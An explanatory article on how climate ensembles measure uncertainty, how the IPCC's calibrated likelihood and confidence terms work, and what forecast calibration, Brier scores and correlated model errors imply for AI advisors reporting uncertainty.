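# What AI advisors could learn from climate ensembles about reporting uncertainty

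## Ensembles, uncertainty terms and AI advisors: the background

In climate science, an ensemble is a set of computer simulations that researchers run under deliberately varied conditions to answer the same question. The differences between the simulations, called the ensemble spread, give only a first idea of how uncertain the answer is, because all the simulations may leave out the same thing. Experts therefore weigh the spread against other evidence before they state a range, and they attach words such as "likely" that stand for fixed probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has reported uncertainty in agreed terms since 1990 and has revised those terms several times.

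People now also consult AI advisors, which are AI systems used for forecasts or policy advice. They are usually language models with search and other tools. Someone who asks an AI advisor whether a carbon tax will pass needs to know how sure to be of the answer, much as an engineer reading a sea level projection does.

### Why one simulation is not enough

A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere and the ocean into boxes and calculates how temperature, wind, moisture and other quantities change in each box from one moment to the next. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of boxes in the atmosphere of a typical recent model at about four million, with about ten quantities in each.

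The equations are chaotic, so two weather forecasts that start from almost identical states can diverge strongly within days. Even a perfect model, run once, may therefore produce weather very different from what people experience. The effect weakens in global averages over decades but does not disappear. *Framing, Context and Methods* (Chen, Rojas and colleagues), the opening chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science, illustrates this with 100 runs of a single model. From 2011 to 2021, some runs show the planet warming and others cooling, although the long-term trend is upward. The observed temperature record is likewise one of many that could have occurred.

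A single model also contains choices that other competent modellers would make differently. Clouds and rain showers are smaller than a box, so the model cannot calculate them directly and uses approximate formulas called parameterizations. Several defensible formulas exist for the same process, and they contain constants whose values nobody knows exactly. These choices have a large effect on the results. Williamson and colleagues report that when researchers double the carbon dioxide in current models and let the temperature settle, the models warm by between 1.5 and 6 °C.

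### Three kinds of ensemble

An initial-condition ensemble runs one unchanged model many times from slightly different starting states. One example is the MPI Grand Ensemble, whose 100 runs Chen and colleagues use. Because only the starting state varies, the differences among the runs show how much the simulated climate fluctuates on its own, but not whether the model is right. *Ensembles of climate simulations*, a guide from the Canadian research consortium Ouranos, advises users to check whether large ensembles from other models give similar results.

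A perturbed-parameter ensemble also uses one model, but changes the constants in its formulas. In one run, cloud droplets might turn into rain slightly faster than in another. The UK's Met Office built such an ensemble, QUMP, from its model HadCM3. The method can't test formulas other than the model's own, and Chen and colleagues warn that its estimate of uncertainty may well be too small. In QUMP's runs, one effect of clouds was closely correlated with the model's overall sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Williamson and colleagues point out that this correlation was absent in ensembles drawn from several models, which is a reason for caution, though those ensembles had fewer members.

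A multi-model ensemble is a collection of runs from climate models built by different groups. The best-known ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), whose sixth round, CMIP6, supplied much of the material for the IPCC's 2021 report. Every group uses the same greenhouse gas inputs, so the results differ because the models differ and because each run has its own chance fluctuations. These ensembles are small, typically 10 to 40 models, and many of the models were developed from the same earlier models.

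### Kinds of uncertainty, and which of them can shrink

Internal variability is the climate's own fluctuation, such as El Niño, and initial-condition ensembles sample it. Nobody can predict it more than a few years ahead. Ouranos calls it irreducible, but Chen and colleagues say only that scientists usually cannot reduce the fluctuations, though they can measure their size more precisely. Forecasts that start from the observed state of the climate are the exception, and may narrow the range for the first few years.

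Parametric uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of constants inside a given model, and perturbed-parameter ensembles sample it. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model's equations and included processes are right, and multi-model ensembles sample part of it. Climate scientists often call the two together "model uncertainty". Better observations and physics could in principle reduce both, but progress has been slow. Williamson and colleagues note that after decades of research, the latest models still differ by a factor of three in their sensitivity to carbon dioxide. For both kinds of uncertainty, a probability expresses a degree of belief rather than a frequency. A constant of nature, for example, has only one value. Researchers therefore use Bayesian methods, which revise such beliefs as evidence comes in.

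Scenario uncertainty concerns future human choices. Scientists handle it by giving a separate projection for each set of assumptions about emissions. The 2021 report used five main scenarios, from very low to very high emissions, and did not assess how likely each one was. This uncertainty goes away as people decide what to do, and advances in climate physics will not reduce it.

Which kind of uncertainty matters most depends on how far ahead one looks. As a rule of thumb, according to Cal-Adapt's *Uncertainty* (2026), a guide for Californian planners, internal variability dominates projections less than a decade ahead, model uncertainty those from about 10 to 40 years ahead, and scenario uncertainty those beyond that. Internal variability also depends on the size of the region. It is small for the global mean temperature, but in one regional example from Chen and colleagues, two runs of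 the same model under the same scenario differ by 1 °C in their 2081–2100 averages. Model uncertainty can also outweigh large differences in policy for decades. In the projections for 2041–2060, the slowest-warming run under the highest emissions warms less than the fastest-warming run under the lowest.

Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from chance in the events themselves, so that more data would not remove it, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. Parametric and structural uncertainty are epistemic. Internal variability is only roughly aleatoric, because chaos in a climate model follows fixed equations, and someone who knew the starting state perfectly could predict the fluctuations. They count as aleatoric because nobody will ever know the starting state that well. Scenario uncertainty fits neither term well, since the outcome depends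 on choices that readers of the forecast may make.

### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC assesses published research and runs no climate models of its own. Its authors use two scales to mark how certain their findings are. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out both scales.

| Scale | Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
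| Likelihood | virtually certain | a probability of at least 99% |
| | very likely | at least 90% |
| | likely | at least 66% |
| | about as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| | unlikely | at most 33% |
| | very unlikely | at most 10% |
| | exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |
| Confidence | very low, low, medium, high, very high | the authors' rating of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) together with the agreement (low, medium or high); no probability |

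The likelihood ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely", and the stronger term is more informative. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy and prefer an exact probability when authors have enough information. They also rule out using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

Confidence describes how well a finding is supported, and Mastrandrea and colleagues insist that it is not a probability. A finding can have both a confidence level and a likelihood. Chen and colleagues, for instance, put human-caused warming between about 1750 and the late nineteenth century in a likely range of 0.0 to 0.2 °C, with medium confidence. "Likely" gives the range a probability of about two in three, while "medium confidence" means that the evidence for that statement is only middling. Authors usually reserve likelihood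 words for findings in which they have high or very high confidence, and may then leave the confidence unstated.

Neither scale covers situations where experts cannot agree on which model describes a system, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Climate scientists call this deep uncertainty, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has no way to mark it.

The IPCC calls the whole vocabulary "calibrated language", meaning that authors agree beforehand what each term stands for, so that a chapter on glaciers and a chapter on crops use "likely" in the same way. According to the book chapter *Uncertainty* (2022), only the physical science working group used such terms in the first assessment report, and the fourth report was the first in which all three working groups did. Janzwood noted in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC had kept the 2010 version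 unchanged despite complaints that the differences between its scales were unclear. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a paper written for an IPCC workshop but not endorsed by the Panel, still refers to that version.

### Calibration, coverage, sharpness and the Brier score

Statisticians use "calibration" in a different sense, for how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability, about 70% happen. An organisation can have a strict vocabulary for uncertainty without good calibration, and vice versa. Nobody can judge calibration from one forecast, because events correctly given a 70% probability still fail to happen about three times in ten.

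Coverage, the corresponding idea for ranges, is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. When the IPCC calls a range "very likely", it estimates a 90% chance that the range contains the true value. If only sixty out of a hundred such ranges did, the ranges would have been too narrow.

A forecaster can easily be well calibrated by being vague. Sharpness measures how definite forecasts are, meaning how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1, or how narrow the ranges are. If it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster says 90% on 50 of the days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of which are wet. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but they are sharper. Chen and colleagues describe a similar trade-off among climate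 scientists, who can report a wide range that is reliable but uninformative, or a narrower one that later evidence may overturn.

The Brier score combines calibration and sharpness in one number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is a stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Had the event not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.64. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. In the rainy town the vague forecaster scores 0.21 and the sharp one 0.09.

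The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can influence only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule, and AI developers can use one as a reward in training.

All these measures require forecasts that can be checked against outcomes. Hurricane forecasters get new storms every year and improve their models by comparing predicted tracks with actual ones. Williamson and colleagues observe that there will be only one outcome for the climate of 2100, and that people need the projection now.

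### How an AI advisor can convey uncertainty

Many questions people ask AI advisors are more like the hurricane case than the climate case, because the outcomes are known within weeks or months. For example, someone might ask in January whether a parliament will pass a particular climate bill by December.

The advisor can state a number, such as 70%, which anyone can score in December. But the model generated that number as text, and only a record of many such forecasts would show whether events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

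An AI advisor can instead answer that the bill will "probably" pass. Nobody can score that answer unless the developer has defined "probably", and even a defined term can allow a wide range of scores. On the IPCC's scale, a "likely" forecast could receive a Brier score anywhere from 0 to about 0.12 if the event happens, and anywhere from about 0.44 to 1 if it does not.

The third way is to ask a question repeatedly and measure how much the answers disagree. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model asked the same question twenty times may answer yes fourteen times and no six times. Repeating the question resembles running an initial-condition ensemble, and asking models from several companies resembles running a multi-model one, though so far these are analogies. The split measures how consistent the model's answers are, but a model that has misunderstood the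 bill may give the same wrong answer all twenty times.

Skea and colleagues argue that AI cannot assign confidence and likelihood ratings, because doing so takes human judgement of the evidence and general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident. They attribute such limits to the systems' architecture. But they also name "confidence calibration" as a possible job for small, specialised language models, which seems inconsistent with saying that AI cannot do it. Rating a body of evidence is also a different task from giving a probability for a bill. Researchers can measure overconfidence and test whether training corrects it.

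The first question is whether developers can train AI forecasters and policy advisors to report uncertainty much as climate scientists do, and can test whether they do so. The second is how well the climate scientists' practice has held up. Few studies have directly tested whether the methods of climate science carry over to AI, so measured results should be kept separate from inferences by analogy.

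## Simulation studies: what the spread of a climate ensemble measures

The spread of a climate ensemble reflects whatever the modellers varied, which may be the starting state, the constants or the model itself. Anything they held fixed adds nothing to the spread, even if it is uncertain. In a multi-model ensemble, all three vary at once. Climate scientists have found ways to divide the resulting spread by cause and to check whether the total is as wide as it should be.

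### Dividing the spread by cause

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, divided the uncertainty in climate predictions in a way that later studies still use. They used 45 simulated temperature records, one from each of 15 CMIP3 models under each of three emissions scenarios.

They first fitted a smooth curve (a fourth-order polynomial) to each record from 1950 to 2099. They treated the curve as the model's response to greenhouse gases and the wiggles around it as internal variability. They averaged the variance of the wiggles over the models to get V, which they assumed to be constant over time. For yearly global temperature, the wiggles had a standard deviation of about 0.12 °C, close to the 0.10 °C that the same procedure gives for observations.

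Next they compared the curves. For a given year t, they calculated the variance between the models within each scenario and averaged it over the three scenarios, which gives the model uncertainty M(t). Then they averaged the models within each scenario and calculated the variance of the three averages, which gives the scenario uncertainty S(t). The total is the sum:

T(t) = V + M(t) + S(t)

Suppose two models project 1.0 and 2.0 °C of warming by 2050 under low emissions, and 1.4 and 2.4 °C under high emissions, with internal variability of 0.1 °C. Within each scenario, the models lie 0.5 °C either side of their average, so the variance from model differences (M) is 0.5², or 0.25. The scenario averages, 1.5 and 1.9 °C, lie 0.2 °C either side of their own average, so the variance from scenarios (S) is 0.2², or 0.04. The variance from internal variability (V) is 0.1², or 0.01. Model differences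 make up 83% of the total variance of 0.30, scenarios 13% and internal variability 3%.

Hawkins and Sutton also gave less weight to models that had warmed too much or too little by 2000. The observed warming relative to the 1971–2000 average was 0.25 °C, and a model that had warmed by 0.50 °C counted half as much as one that matched. The weighting made little difference to the results.

The shares change with lead time. In most regions, 40–60% of the uncertainty in predictions for the coming decade comes from internal variability. By the fourth decade, model differences dominate almost everywhere, and at high latitudes they account for more than 70%. By the ninth decade, the choice of scenario matters most over much of the globe, though model differences are still the largest source at high latitudes. Hawkins and Sutton also divided the uncertainty by the expected warming. On that measure,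 projections of global temperature are most certain about 40 years ahead. Before then, internal variability is large compared with the warming, and afterwards the scenarios diverge. For the British Isles, where internal variability is larger, projections are most certain about 65 years ahead.

Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) point out in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* that nobody has given the scenarios probabilities, so the average of all scenarios is no more likely than any one of them. The scenario share, S(t), therefore depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. Adding a more extreme one would increase S(t), even though nobody had learned anything new about the future.

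### Large ensembles from single models

Scientists who rely on a fitted curve can mistake a natural swing lasting several decades for a response to greenhouse gases. Large initial-condition ensembles avoid this problem because averaging many runs of one model largely cancels the natural fluctuations and leaves the model's response.

Lehner and colleagues used seven such ensembles, with 16 to 100 runs each, to repeat the division without fitting curves. They also tested Hawkins and Sutton's 2009 method by taking the runs of a single model, treating each run as if it came from a different model, and fitting curves to them. Since there was only one model, the correct model uncertainty was zero. For global temperature, the method attributed about 10% of the total uncertainty to model differences around 2020, and less than 5% by 2040. For the British Isles, the error peaked at between 10% and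 50%, depending on which model supplied the runs. The 2009 method therefore works well for the whole planet, but in small regions it can attribute chance variation to differences between models.

The overall sequence held for global temperature, but other quantities behave differently. For winter precipitation near Seattle, internal variability still accounts for over 70% of the uncertainty at the end of the century. Deser, Lehner and colleagues conclude in *Insights from earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects* that internal variability puts irreducible limits on the accuracy of projections, especially for regions and for single decades.

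Large ensembles measure the fluctuations of a model's climate, which may be larger or smaller than those of the real climate. Lehner and colleagues used seven models to estimate internal variability. For summer rainfall in the Sahel, its share of the uncertainty in the first half of the century ranged from about 40% to 80%, depending on the model. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026), which uses a large regional ensemble, calls this kind of spread "pseudo-aleatoric" because its randomness comes from a model.

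The shares also depend on which models are in the ensemble. Lehner and colleagues attribute 26% of the variance in global mean temperature for 2045–2054 to model differences in CMIP5, and 65% in CMIP6. CMIP6 contains more models that warm strongly, some of them probably too strongly. Its scenarios also start to diverge in 2015 instead of 2006, so they have less time to separate. Much of the change between the two figures comes from the make-up of the ensemble and the starting date, but a planner who compared them might think that scientists had become less sure of the physics.

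### Changing the constants in one model

CMIP models differ in their constants as well as their formulas. Lehner and colleagues explain that nobody can separate the effects of these two differences within CMIP, because that would require perturbed-parameter ensembles from many different models. But researchers can compare one such ensemble with the CMIP models.

Duffy, Medeiros and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbing parameters to understand cloud contributions to climate change*, studied cloud feedback, the extra heat the planet gains or loses because its clouds change as it warms. They used CAM6, an atmosphere model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, and varied 45 of its constants together within ranges that experts considered plausible. Each of 262 versions simulated today's climate and a climate with the sea surface 4 °C warmer. The researchers then dropped versions whose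 energy balance differed too much from the standard version's, which left 206.

Cloud feedback differed by 1.22 watts per square metre per degree of warming between the lowest and highest versions. Among CMIP6 models run in a similar atmosphere-only setup, the range was 0.85. Duffy and colleagues call the two ranges comparable, but a range tends to grow with the number of runs, and ensembles of different models have far fewer runs.

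Duffy and colleagues warn that there was no reason to expect this similarity in advance. They varied one model's constants systematically, whereas the CMIP6 models differ in whatever ways their builders happened to choose. Varying constants may therefore not be a reliable, easy substitute for building many models. The ranges may be similar because changing constants and changing formulas affect the same cloud processes. For example, the size at which ice crystals turn into snow accounted for about 0.25 of the range in CAM6, and another group might change the same process by writing a different formula for it. If a process responds only to constants or only to formulas, the ranges could differ widely.

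Ensembles with similar widths can still give different answers. Cloud feedback was higher on average in the CAM6 ensemble than in the other models, mainly because high clouds rose in a way that trapped more heat. Structure also mattered in the change from the previous version, CAM5, to CAM6, which raised cloud feedback by 0.27. Using a simple statistical model, Duffy and colleagues estimated that only 0.01 of this increase came from new values for the constants. They attribute the rest to changes in the formulas.

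In *Micro and macro parametric uncertainty in climate change prediction*, published in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*, de Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth (2025) compared the effects of small errors in a climate model's constants with those of small errors in its starting state. Their model had only five equations, three for the atmosphere and two for the ocean, so they could run it very many times. They ran an initial-condition ensemble and a perturbed-parameter ensemble whose constants differed only slightly, as if scientists knew them well but not perfectly. The standard deviation in the perturbed-parameter ensemble was roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times as large as in the initial-condition ensemble, and larger errors in the constants could increase it further.

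Five equations cannot show how large the ratio would be in a full climate model. But the result suggests that the large single-model ensembles described above may leave out much of the uncertainty even when their constants are nearly right. Testing this in a full model would take a lot of computing, since such models have hundreds of adjustable constants.

### Does the spread match the error?

Dividing up the spread does not show whether it is wide enough. Hawkins and Sutton caution that their figures measure how much predictions differ from one another, and that weather research has rarely found a simple relationship between those differences and the size of the predictions' errors.

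Forecasters test the relationship by asking whether reality behaves like one more member of the ensemble. Suppose that it does, and that the members and the outcome are independent draws from one distribution with variance s². The outcome then differs from the centre of the distribution with variance s², and the average of N members differs from it with variance s²/N. The squared error of the ensemble average should therefore be, on average,

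s²(1 + 1/N)

With 20 members this is 1.05 s², so the typical error should be almost the same as the spread. To check, forecasters collect many past forecasts, group them by spread and compare spread with error in each group. Where the spread is 1 °C, the typical error should also be about 1 °C. If the typical error in that group is 2 °C, the ensemble is too narrow and anyone who relies on it will be overconfident.

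Weather ensembles often fail in this direction. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) investigates why, using a simple chaotic system common in meteorologists' tests of this kind. The system has eight slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, each interacting with 32 fast ones, which represent processes such as clouds. The researchers treated the full system as reality. Their forecast models calculated only the slow variables and used a formula for the combined effect of the fast ones, much as a climate model does for clouds.

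When the formula gave only the average effect of the fast variables, the ensemble was clearly too narrow, even though its members started from different states, because reality contained disturbances that none of the members had. Varying the formula's coefficients hardly helped, because the researchers had enough data to know them almost exactly. The error came from using a fixed formula at all. (De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth found a much larger effect from changing constants, but they used a different system and chose the changes differently.) The ensemble's spread matched its error most closely when the researchers added random disturbances that persisted from one moment to the next. Even so, the ensembles were narrower relative to their errors at about ten days ahead than at about five.

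Multi-model ensembles include more sources of difference but can be wrong in other ways. Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008), in *Towards the Probabilistic Earth-System Model*, compared 18 simulations made for the IPCC's 2007 report with temperatures from 1971 to 1990. At each place they found the temperature below which the coldest third of observed seasons lay. About a third of the simulated seasons should also have fallen below it. Allowing for sampling error, this was true over only 16% of the globe for June to August and 19% for December to February. In many parts of the Northern Hemisphere, more than 70% of the simulated summers counted as cold. The main fault there was that the models ran too cold, which a wider spread would not correct.

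Forecasters can correct an ensemble's spread when they have a record of past errors. Palmer and colleagues took seasonal forecasts for 1991 to 2001 from a single model with random disturbances and rescaled them so that their spread matched their errors. Before the correction, a multi-model ensemble of the same size did better more often. Afterwards, the single model was significantly better in 112 of 180 comparisons and significantly worse in two. These results indicate what a correction might achieve, not what it would achieve in use, because the researchers fitted and scored it on the same forecasts and did not correct the multi-model ensemble's spread. Forecasters also cannot correct projections of the climate of 2100 this way, because they have no past errors for it.

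### Shared origins and the effective number of models

An ensemble's spread can be narrow because its models learned from the same source. A recent comparison shows this in AI climate models, which are different from AI advisors. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) compared five AI models with five conventional ones for the years 1979 to 2014 in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*. Developers had trained all five AI models to imitate ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. For monthly land temperature, the variance between the AI models was a third of that between the conventional ones (0.73 against 2.18 square degrees). Internal variability differed much less between the two groups, by about 17%.

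The AI ensemble was too narrow when measured against ERA5. The conventional ensemble was too wide, and its mismatch was larger, so climate ensembles are not always too narrow. Landsberg and colleagues suggest that the AI models agreed so closely because they had all learned the same seasonal cycle. The models agreed less under unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers made the sea surface 2 °C warmer, the variance between the AI models about doubled, although this estimate is imprecise and some models responded in physically impossible ways.

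Conventional models are also related to one another. Modelling groups usually extend their previous model, and some adopt whole components from another group. In the conventional ensemble just described, the Norwegian model NorCPM1 and the American CESM2 were both developed from the same earlier American model. The AI ensemble contains an even closer pair, since ArchesWeatherGen corrects the output of ArchesWeather. Lehner and colleagues cite genealogical studies showing that CMIP models can depend on one another, and note that their own seven models are fairly independent only by coincidence.

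Models can also resemble each other without sharing code. Dethier explains how in *Ensembles as Evidence, Not Experts*, a draft paper in the philosophy of science. Each group tries to build the best model it can, so it copies approaches that have worked, adjusts its model to observations that everyone uses, and abandons versions whose results look too far off. The models then cluster around past successes. Some researchers respond by giving one vote to each institution or family of models rather than to each model.

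A short calculation shows what such ties cost. Let each of N models have an error with mean zero and variance σ², and let the error correlation between any two models be ρ. The variance of the average error contains N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², all divided by N²:

Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/N, so it shrinks towards nothing as models join. If ρ is positive, it never falls below ρσ². The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate. Setting σ²/N_eff equal to the expression above gives

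N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

| Models in the ensemble | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

With an error correlation of 0.3, going from 30 models to 100 adds almost nothing. The limit is 1/ρ, however many models join.

The spread also doesn't reveal correlated errors. When ρ is positive, each model's error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The spread includes only the individual part, because a shared error does not make the models differ. If ρ is 0.8, the spread has a variance of 0.2σ², while the average of a large ensemble has an error variance of about 0.8σ². The typical error of the average is then about twice the spread.

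Spread and error match when ρ is exactly 0.5, which happens when reality behaves like one more member of the ensemble. Every model's error then includes the same gap between reality and the centre of the distribution, and that gap accounts for half of the error variance. Averaging such an ensemble helps less than averaging two independent models, even though its spread matches its error. The effective number therefore measures how much averaging helps, and a low value does not by itself prove that the spread is too narrow.

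In practice, the correlations differ from pair to pair, but the formula can only use one typical value. Scientists can estimate that value for errors in simulations of past climate, but not for errors in projections for 2100. Researchers can measure it directly for language models answering questions with known answers.

### Can spread be read as probability?

Climate scientists often treat the spread of an ensemble as a probability distribution. For example, if 9 out of 30 models project more than 4 °C of warming, this approach gives a 30% chance of such warming. Most philosophers of science object to this inference.

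Critics object that the models in an ensemble are not a random sample of all the plausible ways to represent the climate, which they would need to be for counting them to give a probability. CMIP accepts the models that groups happen to have built, and Palmer and colleagues report that such collections are sometimes dismissed as "ensembles of opportunity". The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) acknowledged that multi-model ensembles explore only a limited range of the uncertainty and that their sensitivities to carbon dioxide are not a representative sample. Adding five related models to the ensemble would change the 30% figure even though the evidence about the climate had not changed.

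Dethier reviews the alternatives critics have proposed. Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav would treat each model's result as a real possibility and draw no conclusion from how many models agree on it. Others would report only the range from the lowest to the highest result. Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg propose imprecise probabilities, which replace a single probability with a set of them. For example, an adviser might put the chance of exceeding 4 °C between 15% and 50%. Their method also takes account of how much is at stake in the decision.

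The defenders argue on practical grounds that many decisions depend on how likely the extremes are. Hawkins and Sutton give the example of a sea wall, which must be built higher, at greater cost, when the upper end of the projected range is more uncertain. An engineer who knows only that a certain sea level is possible cannot tell whether protection against it is worth the money. This shows why a probability would be useful, but not that the models' spread gives the right one.

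Dethier therefore argues instead that the spread is evidence about how far to trust an estimate. If a single model warms by 2.5 °C, scientists can't tell from it whether the true figure might be 2.4 or 4 °C. Ten models that range from 2 to 4 °C give them some indication, even if their exact distribution is unreliable. The spread is also useful within longer calculations. To work out how much of past warming greenhouse gases caused, scientists use models to estimate the pattern of warming that each cause produces, and compare the patterns with observations. They can treat the models' average pattern as exact, which is like rounding partway through a calculation, or carry the differences between the models through to the end. In tests on data with known properties, the methods that kept the differences were more accurate and more reliable.

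Dethier also argues that the complaint about missing extremes applies to the alternatives. Even if ten models were a true random sample, there would be only about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one landed in the most extreme 5% of possibilities. The range from the lowest to the highest model therefore usually stops short of that region, whereas a fitted probability distribution extends beyond the models. This is a strong objection to presenting the range as complete. It has less force against Betz and Katzav's view, since a list of things that could happen need not be presented as exhaustive. And the distribution's tail comes from the shape a statistician chose, so it may be badly wrong.

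Dethier concedes that the most serious objection is practical, that models may miss extremes in ways nobody can correct and so lead to bad policy. If scientists can predict what the models will miss, they can allow for it, as forecasters do when they widen a spread that has been too narrow in the past. For projections of 2100, they have to base the correction on physical reasoning, past climates and judgement, which is why IPCC authors have often stated wider ranges than the models alone would give.

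## Expert assessment: how the IPCC turns model output into a stated range

In its Fifth Assessment Report (2013), the IPCC stated that under a mid-range emissions scenario called RCP4.5, the world would likely be 1.1 to 2.6 °C warmer in 2081–2100 than in 1986–2005. The two temperatures came directly from the CMIP5 models and covered about 90% of the models' distribution. A 90% probability would be "very likely" on the IPCC's scale, but the IPCC judged that the real climate was less certain to fall inside the range, so it used "likely" instead.

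### From evidence to a published sentence

A team of volunteer scientists writes each chapter of an IPCC report. In their guidance for these teams, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask members to agree, before considering any particular result, on how they will reach a collective view. They warn that groups tend to converge on one opinion and become too sure of it, and that estimates often stay too close to the figures in earlier reports, so they suggest that each member write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty.

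The team then gathers its evidence. For the RCP4.5 finding, the IPCC's *Long-term Climate Change*, a chapter of the 2013 report, used one run from each CMIP5 model that had simulated the scenario. The models warmed by about 1.8 °C on average, with a standard deviation of a little under 0.5 °C. The team assumed a normal distribution and took 1.64 standard deviations either side of the average, which gave the range of 1.1 to 2.6 °C. Not every model had run every scenario, so the team also used a statistical imitation of 23 models to fill the gaps, and compared the results with those of a much simpler climate model. Both checks gave similar ranges.

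Next, the team rates the evidence and the agreement. Evidence is strongest when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. Agreement covers the views of the wider scientific community as well as the team's. It differs from consistency, because five studies may give consistent results only because they all use the same short record, and other scientists may still doubt them.

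How much the team knows about a quantity determines what it may report. Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six cases:

| What the team can establish | What it reports |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly known, or nobody can measure them | Ratings of evidence and agreement, without a confidence level |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
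| An order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence alone |
| A probability for an event or a range | A likelihood term, normally only if confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | A graph or a set of percentiles, under the same condition |

Authors may also state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming, as in 2007, when they called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal". Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern and to explain why they included them.

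Finally, the team writes a traceable account, a passage in the chapter explaining how it weighed the evidence and chose its wording. In the account for the RCP4.5 range, the team warns that the range leaves out uncertainty about how much of the carbon dioxide that people emit will stay in the air, because the models received fixed concentrations of the gas. The 2007 report had included that uncertainty, and its ranges ran from 40% below the models' average to 60% above it. For the highest scenario in the 2013 report, the old rule would have given about 2.2 to 5.9 °C, whereas the new report gave 2.6 to 4.8 °C. The team explains that the later range covers fewer sources of uncertainty and that readers should not compare the two. Someone who compared only the summaries might think that scientists had become more certain.

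Authors carry the most important findings from the chapter into its executive summary, with a reference to the traceable account, and then into the Summary for Policymakers. Scientists and governments comment on the drafts. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) describes how authors draft the Summary for Policymakers and governments approve it line by line. The Summary gives the RCP4.5 range as "likely", with a note that the authors allowed for "additional uncertainties or different levels of confidence in models".

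### Why 90% of the models became "likely"

The IPCC's main argument concerned the transient climate response (TCR), the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. In all but the lowest scenario, differences in TCR cause most of the disagreement between models about global temperature after 2050. Scientists had also estimated TCR from other kinds of evidence. Based on all the evidence, the IPCC judged that TCR was "likely" to fall within a range similar to the models' 5–95% range. Since the models' range for TCR therefore merited only the word "likely", their 5–95% range for the resulting warming should be called "likely" too.

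The weaker word also allowed for uncertainty about radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences trap. The IPCC had high confidence in the result for the end of the century but only medium confidence for the middle, when forcing and chance fluctuations matter more. It applied the argument only to global temperature. For most other quantities, it gave the models' standard deviation as an indication of spread, not as a formal statement of uncertainty.

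A normal distribution shows how much the change of wording matters. Its central 90% extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, and its central 66% extends only 0.954. Suppose that a range with half-width h contains 90% of the models but has only a 66% chance of containing the true value. Then

σ(models) = h/1.645 and σ(assessed) = h/0.954

σ(assessed)/σ(models) = 1.645/0.954 ≈ 1.7

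For RCP4.5, h is 0.75 °C, so the standard deviation rises from 0.46 to 0.79 °C. The range with a 90% chance of containing the true value is then about 0.6 to 3.1 °C. The chance of more than 2.6 °C of warming rises from 5% to 17%, and the chance of more than 3.1 °C rises from well under 1% to about 5%. This change matters far more to someone who builds for the worst case than to someone who plans for the average.

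The variance roughly triples, so the uncertainty missing from the models' spread has about twice the variance of the spread. A large ensemble would have the same mismatch between spread and error if the error correlation between its models were about 0.75. The IPCC did not derive its wording from such a figure, but it shows roughly how much shared error the word "likely" can allow for.

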